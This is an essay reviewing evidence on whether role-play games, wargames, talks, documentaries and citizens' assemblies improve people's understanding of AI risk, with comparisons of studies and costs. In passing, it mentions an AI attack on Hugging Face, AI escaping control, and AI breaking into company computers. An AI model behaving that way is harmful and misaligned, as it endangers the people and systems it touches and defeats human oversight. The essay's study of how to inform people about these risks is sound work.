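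The longest follow-up is more encouraging. Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action*, studied 1,246 people who took part in a newer game built around En-ROADS. They report that gains in knowledge and engagement lasted six months and led to real-world action. However, Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025), a summary by the organisation behind the game, explains that participants were the ones who attributed these actions to the simulation. People are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise, and they may give a memorable event too much credit. A smaller study by Pfirman, O'Garra and colleagues, *"Stickier" learning through gameplay*, did compare a card game about the Arctic with an illustrated article. The game taught as much as the article at first and more after four weeks,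 though the study had only 41 participants.

### Serious games in general

Researchers have extensively studied serious games, meaning games with a purpose other than entertainment. Traci Sitzmann (2011) combined 65 samples of people who learned from computer simulation games, 6,476 trainees in all. Those who learned from the games scored 11% higher on factual knowledge, 14% higher on knowing how to do something and 9% higher on later tests of what they remembered than people taught in other ways or not at all. The gap was larger for confidence in their own ability, which was 20% higher.

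Trainees learned more from games than from lectures and other passive teaching, but less than they did from alternatives that also kept them active, such as working through problems. Sitzmann also found signs that studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published, which would make the averages too high.

Pieter Wouters and colleagues (2013) compared serious games with conventional teaching only. Across 77 comparisons, people who played the games learned more, by 0.29 standard deviations, and remembered more later, by 0.36. The learning result means that a typical player learned more than about 61% of the people taught conventionally. The games were not significantly more motivating. The games worked better when players had several sessions, played in groups and received other teaching as well.

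A typical AI exercise is played in a group but lasts only one session. Most of these studies, like the research on debriefs, also cover skills and subjects where a test can mark answers right or wrong. We can't infer from them whether players will judge the danger of an AI race more accurately, and research on misinformation games shows that attempts to improve players' judgment can go badly wrong.

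### More suspicious or better at judging?

In Bad News, players build a fake news empire, winning followers by impersonating experts, stirring up anger and spreading conspiracy theories. The Cambridge psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden developed the game with a Dutch media group, on the theory that people who have practised manipulation will recognise it later. In 2019 Roozenbeek and van der Linden reported that about 15,000 players, on average, found misleading headlines less reliable after the game than before.

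But a player could achieve that by distrusting everything. Suppose a player judges 100 false headlines and 100 true ones. The table compares the player's starting point with two possible results of the game.

| | False headlines called false | True headlines called false | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the game | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| After, if the player is only more suspicious | 75 | 35 | 40 |
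| After, if the player judges better | 75 | 20 | 55 |

Looking only at responses to false headlines cannot show whether players have become better at spotting false news or more inclined to call any news false. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!, with a method that separates the two effects. When the true and false items were comparable, the games had made players more likely to call any news false but no better at telling true from false.

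The developers replied with new experiments. In 2024 Johannes Leder, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and others found that players became better at telling misinformation from reliable content when the game came with an exercise that gave feedback on their judgements. This partly supports the criticism, since the game needed the added exercise. A later meta-analysis by Almog Simchon, van der Linden and colleagues covered more than 30 experiments on this kind of training, with videos as well as games. It found that the training improved judgement overall without making people more suspicious in general. The dispute is therefore about how well particular games work, and the case for adding feedback is strong either way.

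SRI's *Developing and Evaluating A Game-Based Approach to Media Literacy* describes Agents of Influence, a spy game in which students investigate misinformation. In a recent trial, researchers randomly assigned teachers to use the game or continue their usual lessons. Students who played were more confident about communicating online but not significantly better at identifying misinformation, a combination that may not make them safer. The misinformation test was not very reliable, so it may have missed a real improvement.

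Games on other subjects have also cast the player as the culprit. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Prompt Humans?*, had 23 people play a scientist who travels back in time and talks journalists and politicians out of clean energy. Afterwards the players intended to behave more sustainably, although their attitudes had improved only slightly. The study did not measure whether players could tell a good environmental claim from a bad one.

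An official who left a game about AI with this kind of general suspicion would believe every alarming story about AI and no reassuring one. The official might sound well informed about the risks, but would trust a company that paid for thorough outside testing and published the results no more than a rival that had only issued a press release. Companies would then have less reason to test. The trial in which people played a language model hinted at this problem, because its players were also less likely to give to Save the Children.

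An evaluator can test whether a game improves players' judgment by asking them, before and after playing, how strongly they believe a mix of claims. The mix should include alarming claims that are well supported, such as METR's account of the attack on Hugging Face, alarming claims that are baseless, and both sound and unsound reassurances. If belief in all the alarming claims rises equally, the game has made players more worried but no better at telling which claims are well supported. The facilitator can then go through the claims in the debrief and tell players which ones they got wrong.

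### Dark Winter and Proud Prophet

Surveys of students say little about whether a game can move a government. People who believe that it can usually cite two American exercises.

In the Dark Winter exercise, held at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington in June 2001, former senior officials played the National Security Council during a simulated smallpox outbreak in Oklahoma City, Atlanta and Philadelphia. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Frank Keating, then governor of Oklahoma, played himself. The country had only about 12 million doses of vaccine, far too few, so the players soon had to decide who would get it. By the end of the exercise, the disease had reached 25 states and killed 1,000 people, and it was forecast to get much worse.

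The direct influence on Congress is easy to document. Within weeks, organisers and players described the exercise at hearings, where Nunn called the country's lack of preparation a real emergency. Journalists later reported that Vice President Dick Cheney watched a video of it soon after the 11 September attacks. That autumn, the government decided to buy enough smallpox vaccine for every American.

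The vaccine stockpile can't simply be credited to Dark Winter, because the government had already ordered 40 million doses in 2000, the year before the exercise. Then, in October and November 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people, and a real biological attack is a much more obvious reason for buying vaccine than a simulated one. Dark Winter probably helped by showing politicians clearly what a shortage would mean, so that they knew what to ask for when the money became available, but nobody can say how many doses the country would have bought without it.

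The exercise also shows the risk of basing an influential scenario on a disputed number. Its designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others. Later in 2001, Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated from historical outbreaks that the figure would be between 3.5 and 6, although spread in hospitals could push it higher early on. At the designers' rate, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection, compared with 43 to 216 at the lower rates. Officials who concluded that only mass vaccination could stop smallpox may have done so because of the designers' assumption. For AI, the equivalent numbers are how fast a system can improve itself and how likely it is to escape control, and there are no past cases from which to estimate them.

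Proud Prophet was a secret Pentagon wargame about a war with the Soviet Union, held in June 1983. The best-known account is in a 2012 book by Paul Bracken, a strategist who took part. According to Bracken, the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the top US military officer, General John Vessey, played using actual war plans. In the game, American attempts to fight a limited nuclear war failed, the Soviet side responded with an all-out attack, and half a billion people died. Bracken writes that the shock led the government to drop reckless ideas about limited strikes and to tone down its language.

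If so, this would be the best example of a game changing the minds of people in power. It had the right players, unlike almost all AI exercises. But the claim about its effects rests largely on one participant's judgement, published 29 years later, and the Pentagon has released its own report only with heavy redactions.

The public record does not fit the claim well. President Reagan said in a radio address in April 1982, more than a year before the game, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The United States also kept limited nuclear options in its war plans for decades afterwards. The softer language of 1984 followed a frightening autumn in which the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner and a NATO exercise alarmed Moscow, so events other than the game may have caused the change.

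Bracken may well be right that Proud Prophet shook the people who played it. To show that it changed policy, a historian would need something written at the time, such as a memo that cites the game as a reason for revising a plan. Organisers of AI exercises can make such evidence much easier to find by asking each official, before play, to write down what their office intends to do about the problem in the scenario, and asking a year later what it did and why.

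## How role-play compares with other ways of informing people

A game of Intelligence Rising takes four hours. In that time, an official could hear a talk about AI, watch a documentary and question an expert for an hour. Whether the game is a better use of the time depends on what the official doesn't yet know.

### What people still need to learn

By autumn 2026, most Americans were already uneasy about AI without having played a game about it. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64% of US adults held that view and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) includes a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

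This worry may not be very strong. In surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). AI may rank higher now, but many people are unaware of the events that would justify a higher rank. Most participants in focus groups from July and August 2026 had not heard about the attack on Hugging Face (Engagious, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

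In the first round of these focus groups, participants supported six proposed measures, including compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, using games to make people more afraid would win few extra supporters for such rules.

Some people reject the danger for reasons that an explanation could address. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looked at why Americans disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The most common reason was that other problems mattered more. But 8.8% said AI would stay under human control, and 5% said it couldn't cause harm because it was not sentient, sophisticated or autonomous. An explanation could point out, for example, that an AI does not have to be sentient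 to break into a company's computers.

Awareness therefore has to include understanding and judgement as well as concern. An aware official can explain why a company that fears an accident might still refuse to wait, and can tell a documented incident from a rumour. If role-play has an advantage over other ways of informing people, it should show up in tests of these abilities.

### Games against videos, texts and lectures

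The best direct comparison comes from research that US intelligence agencies funded to make analysts less biased. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) had people either play a computer game for about 60 minutes or watch a video for about 30. Both taught people about the same three biases, including anchoring, which is giving too much weight to the first number one hears. In the game, players made decisions inside a story. After each level, the game showed players how biased their decisions had been and gave them more practice.

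Participants took tests before the training, immediately after it, and 8 or 12 weeks later. In the second of two experiments, according to Medical Xpress (2016), the game reduced bias by about 32% immediately and 24% in the long term, compared with 25% and 19% for the video. The game's extra half hour therefore added about five percentage points of lasting improvement. In the first experiment, on three other biases, the game's immediate lead was at least 13 points.

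Morewedge and colleagues attribute the game's larger effect to personal feedback and practice. A lecturer could provide both with a quiz, so the result is stronger evidence for interactive teaching than for games. The game was also single-player, so participants could not bargain with or betray each other.

The review *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* describes a later study of one of these games, by Sellier and colleagues, with a result closer to what organisers of AI exercises hope for. Up to 52 days after playing, participants worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without knowing that it tested the training. Players were 19% less likely than untrained people to choose the worse solution, which confirmed their first hypothesis. This is a change in judgement, but the study had no video group, so a video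 might have worked as well.

Role-play adds less when a lecture has already covered the subject. *A controlled trial of mental illness related stigma training for medical students* compared 34 students who heard a lecture with 26 who heard the lecture and also did a role-play. Average knowledge scores rose from 7.0 to 8.1 with the lecture alone and from 7.3 to 8.6 with both, so the role-play group gained only 0.2 points more. In a control group of 50, scores rose from 7.1 to 7.2. Attitude scores changed by 1.1 points with the lecture and 1.7 with both, but the groups were too small to show whether this difference was more than chance.

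Organisers often say that people remember a game for longer. The small study of a card game about the Arctic supported this, but research on misinformation suggests the opposite. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, ran five experiments with 11,759 people. In one, participants read a short text that prepared them for a misleading petition about climate science. In another, they played Bad News, the game about building a fake news empire. The table shows the effects in standard deviations.

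| | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text (1,825 people) | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game (674 people) | 0.78 | 0.24 | Not significant |

The game's effect was no longer statistically significant after nine days, and Maertens and colleagues conclude that the effects of games seem to fade faster than those of texts or videos. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the experiments used different subjects and measures, and the smaller game study was less able to detect a lasting effect. Its margin of error at nine days ran from just below zero to 0.50, which includes the text's 0.38. Stephan Lewandowsky, a co-author, told the University of Oxford (2025) that the effects were "nearly the same" for all three formats, which is a fair description of the first day's results. Whether or not the effects of games fade faster, the experiments don't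 support the idea that a game has a stronger or more lasting effect than a page of text.

How much people remembered best predicted how long the effect lasted. Rereading the text about a week later raised its effect at 29 days from 0.28 to 0.48, though that gain could be due to chance. Repeating the game had no significant effect. An organiser could still send players a one-page summary a week after a session and test whether it helps, since sending one costs almost nothing.

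None of these studies is about AI, and the trial in which people played a language model could not isolate the effect of the role-play.

### Talks, messages and written scenarios

A single talk can change what people say about the danger of AI. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matched surveys before and after the event.

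In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe if companies went largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, it rose by 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher figure afterwards, and two gave a lower one.

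The audience was unusual, since AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. There was no control group, and the speaker and the moderator wrote up the results themselves. The talk raised concern, but the survey couldn't show whether it improved anyone's understanding or judgement. Before the event, newcomers to the subject and people who knew it well gave similar estimates. Afterwards, newcomers tended to give higher estimates than informed people, and their confidence had risen the most. One would expect better understanding to bring newcomers closer to informed people, not further away, although the informed people may be the ones who are wrong.

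Much shorter messages can also raise concern. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were moderately or much more in favour of federal regulation. In an older experiment, Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, participants' concern rose by an average of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale after they read longer essays on AI risk.

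UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which people read that AI able to replace many kinds of workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who read the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than those who read a distant one. Many AI games rely on a fast timetable to create urgency, and this result suggests that just announcing one isn't enough. Playing through the timetable might work better, but a trial would have to compare the two.

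Trippenbach and colleagues tested which subjects move people most. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a list of 18 and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about human extinction did worst overall. This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether any of them would make someone sign a petition. Three of the four authors work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI policy, and they argue openly for mobilising the public, though people worried about extinction are unlikely to have wanted the messages about it to do poorly.

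The events of 2026 may have changed the ranking. In July, Engagious tried to make catastrophe plausible by quoting warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack, and participants stopped dismissing the later risks as fearmongering. Engagious also made other changes to the script, such as admitting that the subject sounds like science fiction, and its summary gives no figures. But the result makes sense, because a true story can make the danger feel real in a few minutes, as organisers want a game to do, and it is also evidence of the danger, unlike a die roll.

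Written scenarios offer more depth than a message. A reader of *AI 2027* can stop to check a source or argue with a paragraph, which a player with twenty minutes left in a turn can't do. The reader also sees how each step is supposed to lead to the next, but can't try a different decision and see how rivals respond. The AI Futures Project says its first priority is to be correct, its second is to explain its ideas clearly to a wide audience, and its third is perhaps to explain them to particular powerful groups. That order suits a text anyone can read for free, but a game for a dozen people has to give much higher priority to who takes part.

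Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that *AI 2027* has limited influence on the public because people underestimate exponential growth, which makes its later chapters feel unrealistic. They did not test this on readers, but it would be easy to do so by giving one group the scenario and another group a slower version with the same ending.

A text can also ask readers to imagine themselves in a role, as role-play does. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a small experiment, posted on the forum LessWrong, in which 42 people estimated how likely the United States and China were to cooperate on AI in four ways. About half first had to imagine that they were the American president and had just learned of a Chinese breakthrough. Imagining the crisis may have made people more optimistic about cooperation, which is not what one would expect if talk of an arms race encourages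 one. The sample was tiny and came from a chat channel for LessWrong readers. Still, a page of text with an assigned role takes only a few minutes, so people who propose a full game ought to show that it works better.

### Briefings and citizens' assemblies

Legislators can also ask an expert to explain AI to them in private. ControlAI, a British campaign group, has briefed dozens of parliamentarians. The expert can start from what the legislator already knows and answer basic questions that a senior politician would rather not ask in front of colleagues. A minister can also find an hour for a briefing much more easily than an afternoon for a game.

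The weakness of a briefing is that legislators hear one side and don't have to act. They can nod when told that nobody has the authority to shut down a dangerous system. In an exercise, they have to ask for the shutdown and hear three colleagues each explain that it's another department's job. Colleagues who discover this gap in authority together may also find it easier to fix. This advantage is plausible for groups that would actually have to work together, but it largely disappears if the other players are students and analysts.

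Citizens' assemblies work in almost the opposite way to games. Organisers select ordinary people by lot so that the group resembles the population, pay them for their time, and let them question experts who disagree. The members then deliberate and write recommendations. Belgium held an assembly on AI in early 2024, where 60 people met over three weekends.

Members of an assembly speak for themselves. A warehouse worker who has lost a shift to a scheduling program can describe what happened, while an AI race game has no role for that worker. Members also have time to hear a claim one day and challenge it the next. The organisers still influence the result by choosing the experts and framing the question, but they don't announce outcomes such as the end of the world, as a game's facilitator can. However, an assembly gives its members little experience of acting under pressure or against a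 rival with secrets. An assembly is better for deciding what the public would accept from a hiring program, while a game is better for showing why two governments that both want a treaty might fail to sign one.

An assembly's main limitation is its size, and researchers are looking for cheaper ways to consult more people. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) explores using AI agents for this. In one of its experiments, an agent asks a person about their opinions one question at a time and ends the conversation with its fourth message. In *Gaming as a Medium for the Expression of Citizens' Views*, Griffiths, Ower and colleagues (2025) placed a survey on climate change inside SMITE, a commercial video game, to carry players' views to policymakers. The respondents were heavily skewed towards men aged 18 to 35 and people in the United States. Both methods can reach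 far more people than an assembly, but their few short questions record the opinions people already have, rather than what they think after learning about the subject and listening to one another, as they do in an assembly.

### What a game has to achieve to justify its cost

The table compares how long each method takes, excluding preparation, venues and travel. It assumes that all participants would be suitable for any method.

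| Method | Organisers' hours per participant | Participant's own hours | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Talk: one speaker, 100 people, one hour | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |
| Private briefing: one expert, one official, one hour | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Short crisis exercise: three staff, 13 players, two hours | 0.46 | 2 | 2.46 |
| Game: two facilitators, ten players, four hours | 0.8 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Citizens' assembly: ten staff, 60 members, six seven-hour days | 7 | 42 | 49 |

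Two facilitators who run a four-hour game for ten players spend 0.8 hours of their combined time per player. A speaker who gives a one-hour talk to 100 people spends 0.01 hours per listener. If facilitators' time is the scarce resource, the game has to do 80 times as much good per person as the talk to use that time equally well. Most games of Intelligence Rising had only one facilitator, which would halve the figure to 40.

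The game's effect can be larger, last longer, or both. If a talk's effect lasts a week, a game's effect of the same size would have to last 80 weeks, or about a year and a half. An effect four times as large would have to last 20 weeks.

The comparison is much more favorable to the game when it includes the participants' time. The total is then 4.8 hours for the game and 1.01 for the alternative, so the game has to do a little under five times as much good. An effect twice as large that lasts about two and a half times as long would be enough. This comparison is fairer when the participants are busy people, because their four hours are worth more than the facilitator's share of the time.

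The game can't raise as much concern per hour of facilitators' time as other methods can. The Harvard event raised the average estimate of the risk by about six percentage points. An effect eighty times as large would be 480 points, which is impossible on a scale that stops at 100. Even an effect five times as large would be 30 points, and an organiser should be worried if an afternoon of fiction changed people's estimates that much.

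A game has more room to succeed at improving judgement, but direct comparisons don't show a large enough advantage. In the second experiment by Morewedge and colleagues, the game's long-term effect was about 1.25 times the video's, but the game took twice as long. The case for AI role-play has to rest on understanding and judgement, since cheaper methods can raise concern, but nobody has yet made that case with AI as the subject. The most promising benefit to look for is understanding that a talk can't easily give, such as how a rival will respond to an offer. Green's role-players predicted this far better than people working alone, though nobody tested what each player had learned.

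Software could reduce the work of running role-play. *Ethics Training Agents* notes that role-play is harder to scale than lectures because it needs so much facilitation, time and coordination. Its developers built a version of Judgment Call in which a language model runs the discussion and other models take part with different ethical outlooks. They tested it with 45 science and engineering students in sessions of about 75 minutes, short enough for one class, and report that it helped students take other perspectives and had a positive influence on their sensitivity to ethical issues. Even if a model replaced both facilitators in the four-hour game, the game would still have to do about four times as much good as the talk to justify the players' time. A model would also make the same mistakes as an automated referee, though these matter less in a discussion of product reviews than in a ruling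 on what China would do.

A few influential players could change this comparison. Suppose that two of the ten players are legislators, and that the game affects each person as much as the talk would. To make up for a factor of 80, each legislator changing their mind would have to matter as much as 396 ordinary listeners changing theirs. If the game is three times as effective per person, the figure falls to about 130. Changing the mind of the chair of a committee drafting an AI law might well matter that much.

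This argument works only if the legislators would not have come to the talk. If they would have come anyway, their importance raises the value of both events. An organiser can also reach them with private briefings. A game with two legislators uses eight facilitator hours, or four for each legislator, while a briefing uses one. If all ten players are legislators, the game uses slightly less facilitator time per legislator than a briefing (0.8 hours), but it takes four hours of each legislator's time instead of one. The game therefore makes most sense when all the players will have to deal with one another in a crisis, and least for a mixed group with one minister.

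### Putting a game on film

Unlike a role-playing game, a film costs a great deal to make and almost nothing to show to one more person. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) is an interview about the best-known recent example, a documentary in which the director Daniel Roher talks to AI executives, researchers and critics. According to AI CERTs' *AI Apocalypse Documentary Spurs Governance Debate*, the film opened in more than 800 American cinemas in March 2026 and took about $646,000 in its first weekend. At $12 a ticket, that would be about 54,000 people. Reaching as many with ten-player games would take about 5,400 sessions and some 43,000 facilitator hours.

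The film also reached people who write about policy. The National Interest's *The One Movie You Have to See to Understand the Promise* (2026) praised it for covering the debate without oversimplifying it and argued that it showed why Congress could not stay passive. Elizabeth Weitzman (2026), reviewing Nick Holt's ominous documentary *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* for TheWrap, found it informative but likely to make viewers anxious. However, neither review measures what audiences learned.

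Films about AI that reach a large audience don't always warn about its risks. *There's a Hit Movie Set Deep Inside an AI Lab* (Cohen, 2026) reports that *The Thinking Game*, a documentary about Google DeepMind, had nearly 300 million views on YouTube. The project began when Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, gave a favourite film-maker extraordinary access to it. A view may be far less than a full viewing, but a game about AI is unlikely to come close to that number.

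A documentary can explain a race dynamic quickly, but its viewers never have to give up a lead to act on what they hear. Tristan Harris, a campaigner who appears in *The AI Doc*, told Democracy Now! that the race changes once people fear everybody losing more than they fear losing to a rival. Players of Intelligence Rising have to choose between those two risks on the last turn.

The film *Intelligence Rising*, by Elena Andreicheva, tries to combine the two methods by showing senior figures playing a wargame about AI. It shares its name with the Cambridge game, but the British Council's film database credits the wargame to Marc Warner, who heads the AI company Faculty. SXSW London lists the retired generals Stanley McChrystal and Patrick Sanders, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Jaan Tallinn among the cast. The game is set ten years in the future, according to the Belgian festival Docville.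 An earlier documentary, Sundance Institute's *War Game* (2024), showed former American officials and politicians responding to a simulated coup.

The film premiered at the CPH:DOX festival in Copenhagen in March 2026 and reached London in June. It runs 75 minutes, and its sales agent, Autlook, also offers a 55-minute version. Most of its known screenings have been at festivals, where many viewers are probably already interested in the subject. The Transilvania film festival followed its screening with a debate on the future of AI, which gave viewers something like a debrief.

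The film's makers promise "a stark warning" in the synopsis in the British Council's database, but on their fundraising page, Creative Visions' *We can make AI's hardest decisions feel real*, they insist that the film is a rehearsal and not a warning. It may have been a rehearsal for the people at the table, but viewers only watch it happen, which leaves their own offices no better prepared.

Elena Rubashevska (2026), in a review for the magazine El Hype, thought that the ominous music and futuristic set left viewers little room to think about the arguments. Rubashevska also pointed out that the players knew the cameras were on them, found the game overwhelmingly Western and male, and doubted that people who follow AI would learn much. The cameras are a serious problem if the players' choices are treated as evidence, because a retired general who might bluff or panic in private has a reputation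 to protect on screen.

There is some good evidence that people can also learn by watching others play. In *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020) randomly assigned 277 people to play one of the games about bias, watch another person's game live on their own screen, watch the instructional video, or receive no training. Watching someone play reduced bias more than no training did. Across their experiments, they found that learning by observation could be as effective as direct instruction.

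That is encouraging for a filmed game, but these viewers saw the whole hour, including the explanations and feedback after each level. A film-maker who has to cut four hours to 75 minutes will keep the confrontation and lose much of the reasoning. The 1965 smoking experiment is another reason for caution, because acting out a scene changed people more than listening to one did. Watching may teach people a rule for better decisions without making a danger feel personal.

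No published study appears to have measured how the film *Intelligence Rising* affects its viewers. Its makers plan to show it to decision-makers in government and business, and to pair some screenings with short "wargame tasters" for the public. The organisers could run a simple test by tossing a coin before each screening to decide whether the audience will play afterwards or spend the same time in discussion. A month later, they could ask both groups to explain why the players in the film acted as they did, and what would have made an agreement hold.
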